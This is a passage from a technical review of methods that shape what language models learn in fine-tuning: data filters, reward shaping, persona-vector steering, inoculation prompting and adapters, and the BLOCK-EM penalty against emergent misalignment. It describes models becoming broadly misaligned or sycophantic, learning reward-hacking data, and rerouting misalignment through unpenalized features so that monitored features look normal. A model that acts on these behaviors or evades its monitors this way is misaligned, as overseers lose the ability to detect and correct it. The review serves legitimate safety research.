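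The closest comparison involved safeguards. DPO on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Some of the preference pairs responsible for this present a request as fiction, such as asking the model to play a rogue AI that locates a drug dealer. The chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci, reports that Goodfire traced part of the safety loss to such pairs, but does not replicate Goodfire's experiments.

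For each model, the researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on benign prompts from those on harmful ones. They used the model before DPO to score both responses in every pair along this direction. The filter ranked pairs by how far the rejected response's refusal score exceeded the chosen one's, and dropped the top 5%. Reward shaping kept every pair and put the same scores into the DPO loss, rescaled and signed to favor refusal. Each cell below gives the rate of harmful responses, then the rate of compliance with safe requests.

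| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filter | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Both methods kept most or all of DPO's gain in general ability. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, average accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 40.4% to 43.4% with ordinary DPO, 42.9% with the filter and 42.5% with reward shaping.

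Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in every model, but it also led to more refusals of safe requests than filtering did. In three of the four models, it lowered compliance with safe requests below the level before DPO. Reward shaping may have been the stronger treatment, so the table does not establish that it uses the scores better. Bhalla and colleagues tried filters that dropped 1%, 3% or 5% of pairs on the two smallest models, and the 5% filter worked best, so dropping more pairs might have closed some of the gap. Deciding between the methods would require comparing them at the same rate of compliance with safe requests. The 32-billion-parameter model comes closest to that comparison, and the two methods gave quite similar results on it.

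Bhalla and colleagues argue that reward shaping outperforms filtering because filtering can only block the learning of a behavior, while shaping can also amplify one. Their results cast doubt on the claim about filtering. If a filter could only block what DPO teaches, it should at best have returned the rate of harmful responses to its level before DPO. The rate fell well below that level in three models and matched it in the fourth. A likely explanation is that the filter removed pairs in which compliance beat refusal and kept those in which refusal beat compliance, so the remaining data could train the models toward refusal.

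Still, reward shaping can make a pair count for more than usual, which a filter cannot do. For example, suppose a pair's two responses differ by one unit on the rescaled refusal score and the shaping strength is 5, the best setting for the two smallest models. If the chosen response complies, the factor on the pair's update starts at 0.0067 instead of 0.5. The pair then counts for about a seventy-fifth of its usual amount, which is close to deleting it. If the chosen response refuses, the factor starts at 0.993, about double the usual amount, and stays high for longer. When βΔ reaches 3, it is still 0.88, compared with 0.05 in ordinary DPO.

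Shaping also uses small differences between responses throughout the dataset, so a developer can strengthen a trait that few pairs teach directly. Bhalla and colleagues reversed its sign to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama model more playful. Playfulness rose steadily with λ, but average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points at λ = 1, 3.3 points at λ = 8 and 10.7 points at λ = 32. On one set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 25.5% to almost zero.

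Limiting the offset to relevant pairs avoided most of this loss. The researchers shaped for a poetic style only on the roughly 6,400 pairs (2.4% of the data) whose chosen response was creative writing. Average accuracy then stayed within one point of ordinary DPO's, even at λ = 64. The model's creative writing improved, and its answers to other prompts barely changed. Restricting the penalty in the same way could presumably protect unrelated behavior too, but it would require a second detector to find the relevant prompts.

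The original refusal direction also still controlled refusal much as it had before in models trained with either the filter or reward shaping. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by adding different amounts of the direction to the finished models' activations and measuring how often the models refused. The direction had less effect in models trained with steering on the chosen responses, which suggests that this training changed how the models represent refusal. Steering the rejected responses instead preserved the direction better and, in the 70-billion-parameter model, led to fewer harmful responses (8.8% compared with 17.9%).

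### The detector decides what else changes

The safeguards experiment used one detector per model. To test how much the choice of detector matters, Bhalla and colleagues studied five formatting habits that the Llama model learns from Dolci: bold type, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. A text search can count these exactly, so the results do not depend on a judge model. In each run, the researchers targeted one habit and measured all five. They reported each habit's recovery, where 0% is its rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is its rate before.

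The researchers tested token filtering and reward shaping with the same four kinds of detector. The linear probe and the difference between average activations each use a single direction. The other two are an attention probe, which weighs all the tokens so far, and a single SAE feature for each habit. Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery with little loss of accuracy, although the results varied a lot with the detector. The researchers also filtered whole examples, but they found those by text search, so that comparison changes both the detector and the method.

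Most runs had strong off-target effects. Targeting bold type, for instance, might also reduce tables and emoji. With linear probes, both token filtering and reward shaping acted as though each habit's probe detected elaborate formatting in general. With SAE features, both methods affected the other habits less but also reduced the targeted habit less. The side effects depended on the detector in a similar way for both methods, as one would expect from the exponential formula. If a detector for bold type gives a table half the score of bold type, a penalty of λ on bold type is also a penalty of λ/2 on tables.

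Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the SAE features were more selective because SAEs tend to split a broad concept into narrow ones. One feature might respond to bold type in ordinary text and another to bold type in mathematical typesetting. A penalty on the first doesn't affect tables, but it misses some bold type. Combining all the features for a habit might help, though they did not test this.

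The linear probes may also have been weaker than necessary. Their F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was only 0.67 for bold type and 0.60 for tables on held-out synthetic data. A version trained on labels for individual tokens scored 0.85 and 0.89, but the researchers did not use it in these runs. A better probe might have had fewer off-target effects, but it would not have removed them all. The habits occur together in the data, so even a perfect detector for bold type would reduce tables somewhat.

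### Why token filtering missed diffuse traits

In another experiment, the researchers planted the traits themselves, so they knew exactly which data produced each one. They rewrote 5% of the responses in Dolci's supervised data and replaced 5% of its preference pairs with new ones, in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected response did not. The traits were formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. The goblin habit spread well beyond the planted examples, and goblins appeared in about half of the trained model's answers to a set of reasoning tests.

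Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the planted traits substantially. Token filtering worked well against goblins but less reliably against the other traits. It drops high-scoring words from the loss, which suits a habit that consists of using a particular word. Conflict avoidance is harder to filter this way because an answer can set out two sides and never choose between them without any single word revealing it. If the filter drops "arguably" from the loss, the model still learns from the rest of an answer that takes no position.

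The threshold may have made this worse. The researchers chose it to separate whole responses, each scored by its highest-scoring token, and then applied it to individual tokens. In a formal response, only a few tokens may reach the threshold, while many others contribute to the tone. Reward shaping uses a score for the whole response, so it does not have to locate the trait in particular tokens.

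The experiment did not test filtering out whole examples. Bhalla and colleagues reasoned that deleting all the planted examples would amount to an ordinary training run. That is true of a perfect filter, but it leaves open how a filter with an imperfect detector compares with a penalty that uses the same detector. The detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.96 on synthetic responses, so filtering whole examples might well have matched reward shaping. It would have avoided the weakness of token filtering on diffuse traits, but it would also have removed everything else in the deleted examples.

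### Behaviors that appear only on certain prompts

All the methods did worse on four behaviors that DPO strengthened only for particular kinds of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues found these behaviors by looking for SAE features that separated chosen from rejected responses. They predicted what DPO would change accurately for features that mattered across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but less accurately for prompt-specific features (R² = 0.58). Those features often came from groups of prompts that made up only about 0.1% of the data.

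The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 test prompts per behavior. Lower values are better. Ranges cover the different filters or strengths, and a dash means the researchers reported no such run.

| Behavior | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filter | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Crude fan fiction, average rating | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83–3.91 | – |
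| Invented links on sensitive topics, total | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399–429 |
| Praise for the user on physics prompts, 1–7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80–2.17 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The filter deleted 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link, nearly 4% of the dataset, but undid only about 15% of the increase. Reward shaping undid less, and at its weakest setting the count of invented links was higher than with ordinary DPO. The comparison is uneven, though, because the filter searched the text for links while reward shaping used a direction in the activations.

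The benchmark test comes closer to the 0/1 case in the theory. One run deleted a group of pairs, and others kept the data and added a fixed offset of 2 or 5 to the pairs in a targeted group. An offset of 5 should nearly match deletion at the start of training. The results were 28% and 23%, compared with 25% for ordinary DPO, but with 100 prompts such differences could easily be chance. The methods agreed only in that neither had a clear effect.

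Bhalla and colleagues blame correlations between concepts. For example, flattery on physics questions combines flattery with physics, and a model may learn it partly from pairs that involve only one of the two. Earlier training can matter too. The fan-fiction filters removed at most 0.3% of the preference pairs, but the supervised data in the OLMo pipeline contained a much larger group of similar stories, which a filter on the preference data could not remove.

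Reward shaping had a different limit on general sycophancy. The model already scored high on sycophancy tests before DPO, and DPO changed this only slightly. Stronger shaping brought sycophancy back to about its earlier level but no lower, and eventually reduced accuracy. When a model trains on responses it writes itself, the exponential formula implies that a large enough penalty should remove sycophancy from any source, including the starting model. DPO instead uses fixed pairs, and if both responses in a pair are equally sycophantic, their scores cancel and the offset is zero. The researchers found few pairs in Dolci that clearly taught sycophancy, so the penalty had little to act on.

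## What if every example carries both the wanted and the unwanted lesson?

In DPO, a trait that both responses in a pair share equally cancels out. Supervised fine-tuning has no second response to cancel it, so if a trait appears in every example, the model learns it from every example. Filtering out examples with the trait then removes the whole dataset, leaving no examples to teach the task.

Reweighting can't help either. In the regression model, suppose that every correct answer flatters and every wrong answer is plain, so s always equals c. The prediction w_c c + w_s s then depends only on the sum of the two weights. If c matches the label 80% of the time, the best sum is 0.6, and gradient descent from zero splits it evenly, giving (0.3, 0.3). For a correct answer without flattery, this model predicts 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Reweighting the examples can change the sum but not the split, because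 c and s are equal in every example. An unlimited penalty on w_s gives (0.6, 0). It works because the developer specifies which feature is flattery, and the data don't contain that information.

In several of the datasets behind emergent misalignment, every example carries both lessons. Every program in the insecure-code data has a flaw, and every answer in some maths data is wrong. Deleting the flawed examples would also remove the narrow behavior that experimenters treat as the wanted lesson, so they keep the data and change the activations or the prompt instead.

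### Supplying the trait through the activations

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced preventative steering. One of the paper's test datasets contains only mistaken answers to maths problems, yet models trained on it became malicious and sycophantic and invented facts.

The method starts from a short description of a trait, such as "evil". An automated pipeline writes prompts that draw out opposite behaviors, and the model answers under both kinds. The difference in average activations gives a steering vector v, which Anthropic calls a persona vector. During fine-tuning, the researchers add a multiple of this vector on every forward pass,

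$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

and remove it after training.

Anthropic reports that this kept models well behaved on data that would otherwise have taught them the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering against the vector after ordinary training reversed the damage but made the models less capable.

In a follow-up experiment, the team taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 short conversations. Every example teaches a fact, which is the wanted lesson, but also trains the model to state something it previously had no basis for stating, which is close to what inventing a fact involves. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also invented more. Preventative steering strong enough to bring invention back to its original level left accuracy at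 79%. Steering after training left it at 37% for the same reduction in invention.

MMLU accuracy did not fall under preventative steering in this experiment, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the 14-point loss of facts. Steering's effect on MMLU is also disputed. One reader of the original charts estimated that on "evil" training data, a steering strength of 1 lowered the evil score from about 90% to 50% and MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%, which is more than "little to no" loss. The later experiments don't settle the dispute because they used other training data.

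Steering also changes a model trained on clean data, where a filter would find nothing to delete. When the team steered while training on correct medical answers, sycophancy and invention fell from their original levels to about zero, with almost no change in MMLU. In one preliminary run with the evil vector, MMLU accuracy was 72.3% after steered training, compared with 68.8% after unsteered training and 72.4% before training. Both trained models made medical mistakes in 4% of cases, down from 12% before training. The side effects look mild here, but because steering lowered the traits below their starting levels, it did not reproduce what a filter does.

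### The same vector as a data filter

Persona vectors can also score training examples in advance. For a prompt x with training response y, let y′ be the response that the original model would write itself, and let h̄ be the average activation over a response. The projection difference is

$$d(x,y)=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\big(\bar h(x,y)-\bar h(x,y')\big)$$

Subtracting the model's own response matters because some prompts bring out the trait regardless of the training data. A high d means training on the example would move the model further along v than it already goes.

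The projection difference, averaged over a dataset, predicted well which traits the dataset would teach. Anthropic also tried it on single examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and the lowest-scoring conversations usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a judge model removed the conversations that openly showed the trait. For example, some requests for romantic roleplay scored high for sycophancy although nothing in them looked like flattery.

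So the vector can make a good filter when examples differ in how much of the trait they teach. For the dataset of wrong maths answers, a high average score is only a warning about the dataset as a whole. A developer could drop the highest-scoring fifth, but the remaining answers would also be wrong.

### Supplying the trait through the prompt

Inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted trait in the training prompt, needs no access to activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test in which GPT-4.1 was trained on correct answers to school maths problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Because every answer had both habits, no filter could have removed one and kept the other. With the training prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English and still often used capitals. With a prompt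 requesting capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used them. Inoculating against Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Tan and colleagues added a one-sentence prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit how they are graded, and unpopular opinions about art and music. This sharply reduced emergent misalignment for all three, and the models still showed the narrow behavior when tested without the prompt.

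The prompt's wording has to describe the behavior. On insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt with no mention of errors did not. The researchers also taught a Qwen model to link invented personas with its two habits, such as "Alice" with capital letters. Prompts that relied on these links worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. This fits the idea that the prompt must elicit the trait during training.

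The trait may then stay attached to the prompt. Inoculated models trained on insecure code could still give broadly misaligned answers under the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training and does not ask for malice. *Conditional misalignment* found similar triggers, some of them harmless in meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that comparisons can mislead because removing the prompt at test time changes the context, and the model may express less of everything it learned. When they rephrased the inoculation prompts, the wanted trait came back, but so did more of the unwanted one. This change of context probably explains some of the apparent protection in earlier results.

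### The methods side by side

In June 2026, Maxime Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk compared these methods with a new one in *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. They then keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task from mixed data, and discard the first adapter afterward. The idea is the same as in steering and inoculation, but here the trait comes from the first adapter's weights.

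The comparison covers nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, including academic sources paired with harmful medical advice, and French paired with a letter-shifting cipher. In the clean-data condition, models trained on a full set of examples with the wanted trait and without the unwanted one. The researchers assume a developer would not have such data, and use this condition to measure what perfect replacement data would achieve. It differs from filtering, which would have deleted every example in the mixed data.

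On average, inoculation adapters left less of the unwanted trait than preventative steering, CAFT or inoculation prompting. The basic version kept less of the wanted trait than steering and CAFT did. Two versions with trainable gates, which can turn the adapter down during training, kept at least as much of the wanted trait as steering and CAFT, but they generally suppressed the unwanted trait less than the basic version did. The researchers looked for hidden triggers in three setups. Inoculation prompting left several strong ones, while the basic adapter left none that they could detect beyond those already in the original or clean-trained models.

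The ranking is suggestive at most, because the 95% confidence intervals around the nine-setup averages are wide and results varied a lot between setups. Riché and colleagues say that one cannot tell with confidence how large the improvement is. Three of the nine setups were deliberately hard for inoculation prompting, because the original model could not easily produce the trait on request. That hurts steering too, since a persona vector comes from answers that show the trait. The comparison also sometimes favored the older methods by using the best of several prompts or settings for them.

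When a user asked directly for the unwanted trait, models trained with an inoculation adapter often showed more of it than models trained on clean examples. The two kinds of model could therefore behave alike on ordinary prompts without being equivalent.

### Inoculating only part of the data

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used a real filter in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They built six datasets of 5,000 questions. Each question had two answers, one showing both traits and one showing only the wanted trait, so they could control exactly how many clean examples the training data contained.

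With no clean examples, how well inoculation worked depended on the trait. It cut the score for capital letters from 90.5 to 9.1 on a 100-point scale, and for poetic style from 71.6 to 20.2. The score for harmful financial advice fell only from 94.5 to 84.2, and for dangerous medical advice from 97.5 to 83.8. A likely reason is that the prompts did not elicit the harmful traits well. Riché and colleagues used the same prompts for harmful advice and found that they often failed to elicit it from the original models, perhaps because the models refused.

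In the main comparison, 5% of the examples were clean, about 250 of the 5,000. The filter keeps only those. Full inoculation puts the inoculation prompt on every example. The new method, stratified inoculation, puts it only on the mixed examples and gives the clean ones varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The developer repeats the clean examples until they make up a quarter of training. (In an earlier experiment, *selective inoculation*, inoculating only the bad examples preserved some of the wanted trait.) Each cell gives the wanted score, then the unwanted score, under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt.

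| Wanted / unwanted trait | Ordinary training | Filter | Full inoculation | Stratified inoculation | 5,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 99.5 / 69.2 | 94.0 / 21.7 | 93.6 / 47.1 | 95.4 / 22.9 | 99.8 / 20.9 |
| French / capital letters | 32.0 / 83.0 | 63.8 / 3.4 | 52.9 / 11.5 | 71.2 / 4.7 | 67.1 / 4.6 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 83.4 / 67.4 | 71.6 / 18.5 | 67.9 / 16.4 | 81.0 / 11.4 | 85.0 / 19.6 |
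| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 84.1 / 81.8 | 40.0 / 35.7 | 76.7 / 58.3 | 83.0 / 22.5 | 81.9 / 26.7 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 89.6 / 89.9 | 34.2 / 13.0 | 87.9 / 76.7 | 80.1 / 17.4 | 83.1 / 4.8 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 84.7 / 94.7 | 67.6 / 36.8 | 82.9 / 73.3 | 90.2 / 22.9 | 87.1 / 18.1 |

The filter removed much of the unwanted trait in all six rows, but in the last three it also removed most of the task. The technical-terms model scored 34.2, below the original model's 48.9, and the medical model scored 67.6, barely above its starting point of 63.8. About half of the medical model's answers were too garbled to score, so its figures describe only the other half. Stratified inoculation had a lower unwanted score than full inoculation in all six rows and a higher wanted score in five. For self-introduction and historical context,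 the gain in the wanted score could be due to chance.

This makes filtering look worse than it is, because the filtered model was also trained for only a twentieth as long. In the medical and financial setups, that meant eight optimizer steps. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore reran the filter, repeating the same 250 examples about 20 times to match the full training length. On a scale where 0 is the original model's score for the wanted trait and 1 is the score of the model trained on 5,000 clean examples, the filter's average rose from 0.56 to 0.91, against 0.97 for stratified inoculation. In four of the six setups, the two methods' scores for the wanted trait were within three points. The exceptions were historical context (66.2 against 83.0) and technical terms (73.0 against 80.1).

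After training on repeated examples, the validity check rejected 287 of the financial model's 600 answers as too corrupted to score, compared with 2 after a single pass. In the other five setups, it rejected at most 23. Dymkiewicz and colleagues think the financial model overtrained on the repeated examples, and they leave this run out of their main comparison. I still consider it the fairer test of a filter in the setups where the model stayed coherent.

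The filter also left less of the unwanted trait when the prompt changed. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six kinds of prompt that do not ask for the trait, including some that resemble the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice". On a scale where 0 is the original model and 1 is ordinary training on mixed examples, the unwanted trait averaged 0.046 for the repeated filter and 0.115 for stratified inoculation. In all three harmful-advice setups, prompts resembling the inoculation prompt brought out the most harm after stratified inoculation.

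The French model shows how closely a trait can attach to one sentence. After stratified inoculation, it wrote almost entirely in capitals when given the exact training prompt (90.6), but scored only 14.0 on other requests for capitals. A filtered model never sees the inoculation prompt in training, so it cannot learn this link.

Broad misalignment followed a similar pattern. With full inoculation, 28.5% of coherent answers were misaligned in the financial setup and 11.0% in the sports setup. Stratified inoculation lowered these rates to 12.6% and 2.1%. A single pass over the filtered data gave 4.0% and 6.3%, so filtering did better in the financial setup and stratified inoculation did better in the sports setup.

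### How much separation does a filter need?

Filtering can work even when most of the data carries the trait. In four setups, a filter came close to stratified inoculation when only one example in 20 was clean, provided that training repeated the clean examples enough.

The clean examples have to teach the task. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced them in the French setup with answers that showed neither trait, the model's use of French stayed near its original level. Its use of capitals, the unwanted trait, also stayed low, so a test for capitals alone would have missed the failure to learn French.

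The supposedly clean examples also have to be clean. When the researchers put mixed answers among them in stratified inoculation, the unwanted trait leaked much more. Treating clean answers as mixed had little effect on leakage. A developer with an uncertain detector should therefore count an example as clean only if the detector scores it as clearly clean. This probably applies to filtering as well, but filtering loses more training data because it discards every rejected example, while a model trained with inoculation still learns the task from them.

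The experiments favored filtering in one respect, because the clean examples were a random sample of the same questions and so covered the same range of difficulty as the mixed ones. In real data, the clean answers might come mostly from easy questions, and a model trained only on those could fail to learn the harder part of the task, however often they were repeated. Even with a random sample, fewer examples give less precise estimates. In the regression model, keeping 5% of the data makes the standard error of the wanted weight about 4.5 times as large, and repeating the examples does not reduce it.

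When every example carries both traits, a filter can still select parts of each example. In three of the six setups, the researchers inserted the wanted trait as a separate passage: a self-introduction, a statement of confidence or a piece of history. Training only on those passages might have taught the wanted trait without the unwanted one, although nobody tested this. This approach could not work for French in capital letters, because the same tokens carry both traits. In that case, a developer has to change the activations or the prompt, or rewrite the data.

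## Does a penalized model find another route to the behavior?

A feature penalty lets a developer keep every training example, including those in which the same words teach both the task and the trait. But training still rewards the trait, and the penalty covers only the features the developer has found. If other features can produce the same behavior, the model may learn to use those instead. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence of this in BLOCK-EM, their penalty against emergent misalignment. It worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment came back when training continued.

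### How BLOCK-EM chooses its features

Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with an SAE that splits the output of layer 20 (of 32) into about 131,000 features. To find the few that cause misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu first fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice without a penalty. They then compared this misaligned model with the original in three stages, using 44 prompts that they kept out of the final test.

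1. They ran both models on the prompts and averaged each feature's activation. They kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered with each of these features at a fixed strength. Pushing the original model in the direction of the shift should cause misaligned answers, and pushing the misaligned model the opposite way should reduce them. They kept the best 40 from each group.
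3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining feature and found the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ranked the features by their effect on misalignment at that setting and kept the top 20.

The steering tests matter because a feature can change during fine-tuning without causing misalignment. When the researchers skipped these tests and penalized the 20 features with the largest shifts, misalignment fell much less than with the full procedure. Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment.

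Let K⁺ be the selected features that rose with misalignment and K⁻ those that fell. Written out for both groups, the penalty on each feature's activation z, relative to the frozen original model, is

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\,z^{\theta}_{t,k}-z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\,z^{\text{base}}_{t,k}-z^{\theta}_{t,k}\big)^2\Big]$$

When the researchers randomly swapped features between the K⁺ and K⁻ groups, the penalty suppressed misalignment much less. Penalizing only K⁺ or only K⁻ also suppressed it less than penalizing both.

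### Results after one pass through the data

After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data, 40% of answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. A penalty of λ = 1,000 cut this to 21% with almost no incoherent answers, and the model gave bad financial advice about as reliably as before. At λ = 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

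Much of that incoherence seems to involve the layers above the penalty, which receive no gradient from it and keep adapting to the training text. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its unpenalized level even at λ = 50,000.

Penalizing the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. Across six fine-tuning domains, most of them kinds of bad advice, a penalty of λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the score for the narrow task fell by about 4% of its unpenalized value. Penalizing a larger set of 42 features reduced misalignment by 95% to 98% (the paper's figures vary between passages).

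Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with preventative steering, inoculation prompting, steering the finished model, and KL regularization, which penalizes drift from the original model's output probabilities. Each method's strength is adjustable, so they plotted the reduction in misalignment against how well the model still performed the narrow task. BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than any other method at a similar level of task performance.

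KL regularization did worse partly because it penalizes every change to the output, including the one the developer wants. BLOCK-EM also used more information than KL regularization or inoculation prompting, since its features came from a model that had already become misaligned. A developer cannot select features this way before seeing the failure, although the transfer between domains suggests that features found in one failure can help prevent others.

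### Misalignment returns with more training

When training continued for several passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to the held-out prompts were misaligned. Yet the penalty itself stayed near zero throughout training, so the 20 features had not moved far in the penalized direction, and something else was producing the behavior.

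Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning as the model changed, so the penalty no longer covered what it did at the start. The layers above the penalty might have learned to produce misalignment from activations that looked harmless at layer 20. Or the lower layers might have learned to carry misalignment through layer 20 in directions the penalty did not cover.

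The upper-layer explanation was tested by freezing layers 21 to 32 and repeating the long training. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers cannot be necessary for it.

A second test used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it runs. At each token that the misaligned model generated, the researchers replaced its layer-20 activations with those of the original model. They did not change any weights, including those of the upper layers. Misalignment dropped from 32% to 0%. No answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The upper layers therefore needed a signal already present at layer 20 to produce misalignment.

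Patching replaces everything at layer 20, so it can't identify which features carry that signal. It would work equally well if the 20 original features had changed their meaning. The evidence against such a change is weaker. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite earlier findings that SAE features often keep working after instruction training, and they checked that their SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations accurately.

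Good reconstruction does not guarantee that individual features are stable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. Raw activations changed little, with a cosine similarity above 0.96, but the SAE features diverged. In layer 22 of a model trained on maths problems, the similarity of feature activations to those of the original model was 0.79 after 400 steps and 0.71 after 2,000. A feature can become more or less active without changing its meaning, so this does not show that BLOCK-EM's features drifted, but drift may have contributed.

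The best evidence for rerouting within layer 20 comes from repeating the feature search. The researchers compared the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned, and found a new set of 20 features at the same layer that could also induce and repair misalignment. The model therefore had other directions available, though they were weaker. The amount of misalignment a feature could induce plus the amount it could repair averaged 14 percentage points for the new features, compared with 24 for the original set.

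Penalizing a combined set of 100 old and new features kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. The set's size may explain this result, since larger sets generally suppressed misalignment more, even in short training. Still, rerouting within the layer explains why misalignment returned with the upper layers frozen, why patching layer 20 removed it, and why the penalty stayed near zero. Neither of the other explanations accounts for the new features as naturally.

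### Why deletion does not leave the same pressure

A model with two features shows how a behavior can return while the penalty falls. Suppose features a and b can each produce the trait, and the training text fits best when a + b = 1. The developer penalizes a but does not know about b, so the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-a-b)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}a^2$$

Suppose also that training changes b a hundredth as fast as it changes a. Without a penalty, a ends at 0.99 and b at 0.01, so a search for the feature behind the trait would find a. If λ = 9, both features start at zero and the step size for a is 0.01, training proceeds as follows.

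| Steps | a (penalized) | b (not penalized) | Trait, a + b | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.007 |
| 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.000 |

Early in training, the penalty seems to work, holding the trait at about a tenth of its full level. But the model still fits the text poorly, and the remaining error increases b at every step. As b grows, a shrinks, so the penalty approaches zero as the trait reaches full strength. A stronger penalty does not help in the long run. At λ = 99, a stays near 0.01 early in training instead of 0.10, but b grows about 10% faster because more of the error remains.

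Deleting the examples removes the first term of the loss, so nothing pushes on either feature and both stay at zero however long training lasts. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that gradient descent goes around a constraint, such as a penalty, because the loss can still fall in that direction.

The two-feature model overstates the pressure in BLOCK-EM because it cannot fit its text well without the trait, whereas a language model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and remain harmless elsewhere. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 post by one of the researchers who developed CAFT, emphasizes this difference. It argues that an intervention must be very robust if performing well requires breaking it, but that if training can reach a harmless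 solution instead, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than that solution is to learn.

BLOCK-EM fits the argument for the first pass, when the penalty was enough to tip training toward the narrow solution. Misalignment returned later, which suggests that the broad solution still fitted the data slightly better or was easier to reach by another route. A small advantage can add up over many steps. Misalignment may also return with CAFT and preventative steering, because they leave the same examples in the data, but the experiments with longer training covered only BLOCK-EM.

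Deletion can also fail to remove a trait, because the filter may miss some examples and other data may teach the trait too. But the model will then probably learn the trait through its usual features, where the original detector can still find it. After BLOCK-EM's long training, by contrast, the penalized features looked almost normal while a third of the answers were misaligned. A developer monitoring those features would have thought the penalty had worked.

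Ustaomeroglu and Qu could not include filtering in their comparison, because every financial example contained bad advice. The claim that deletion avoids rerouting therefore rests on the gradient argument, not a direct test.

### Can a detector guide training without wearing out?

Goodfire draws a similar lesson about pressure but is more hopeful about using a model's internals in training. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, argues that developers should use interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, to choose what a model learns from each example. In the essay's example, a model trains on maths answers written in a pirate's voice. An SAE breaks the gradient into components, some related to maths and others to pirate speech, and the developer wants to keep only the maths.

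The essay warns against simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient, because the model will eventually find another way to express what it learns from the data. This agrees with the experiments in which removing a trait's direction from the gradient had almost no effect on the trait. Goodfire's principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with two Goodfire researchers, describes the aim as shaping the loss landscape, or how the loss depends on the parameters. The essay says that algorithms for selective learning exist but does not describe one for the pirate example.

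The main evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues' work on false claims, which used frozen detectors as a reward. Their model, Gemma 3 12B, writes long factual answers. One probe locates each factual claim and another estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes then grade the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains the model to score higher.

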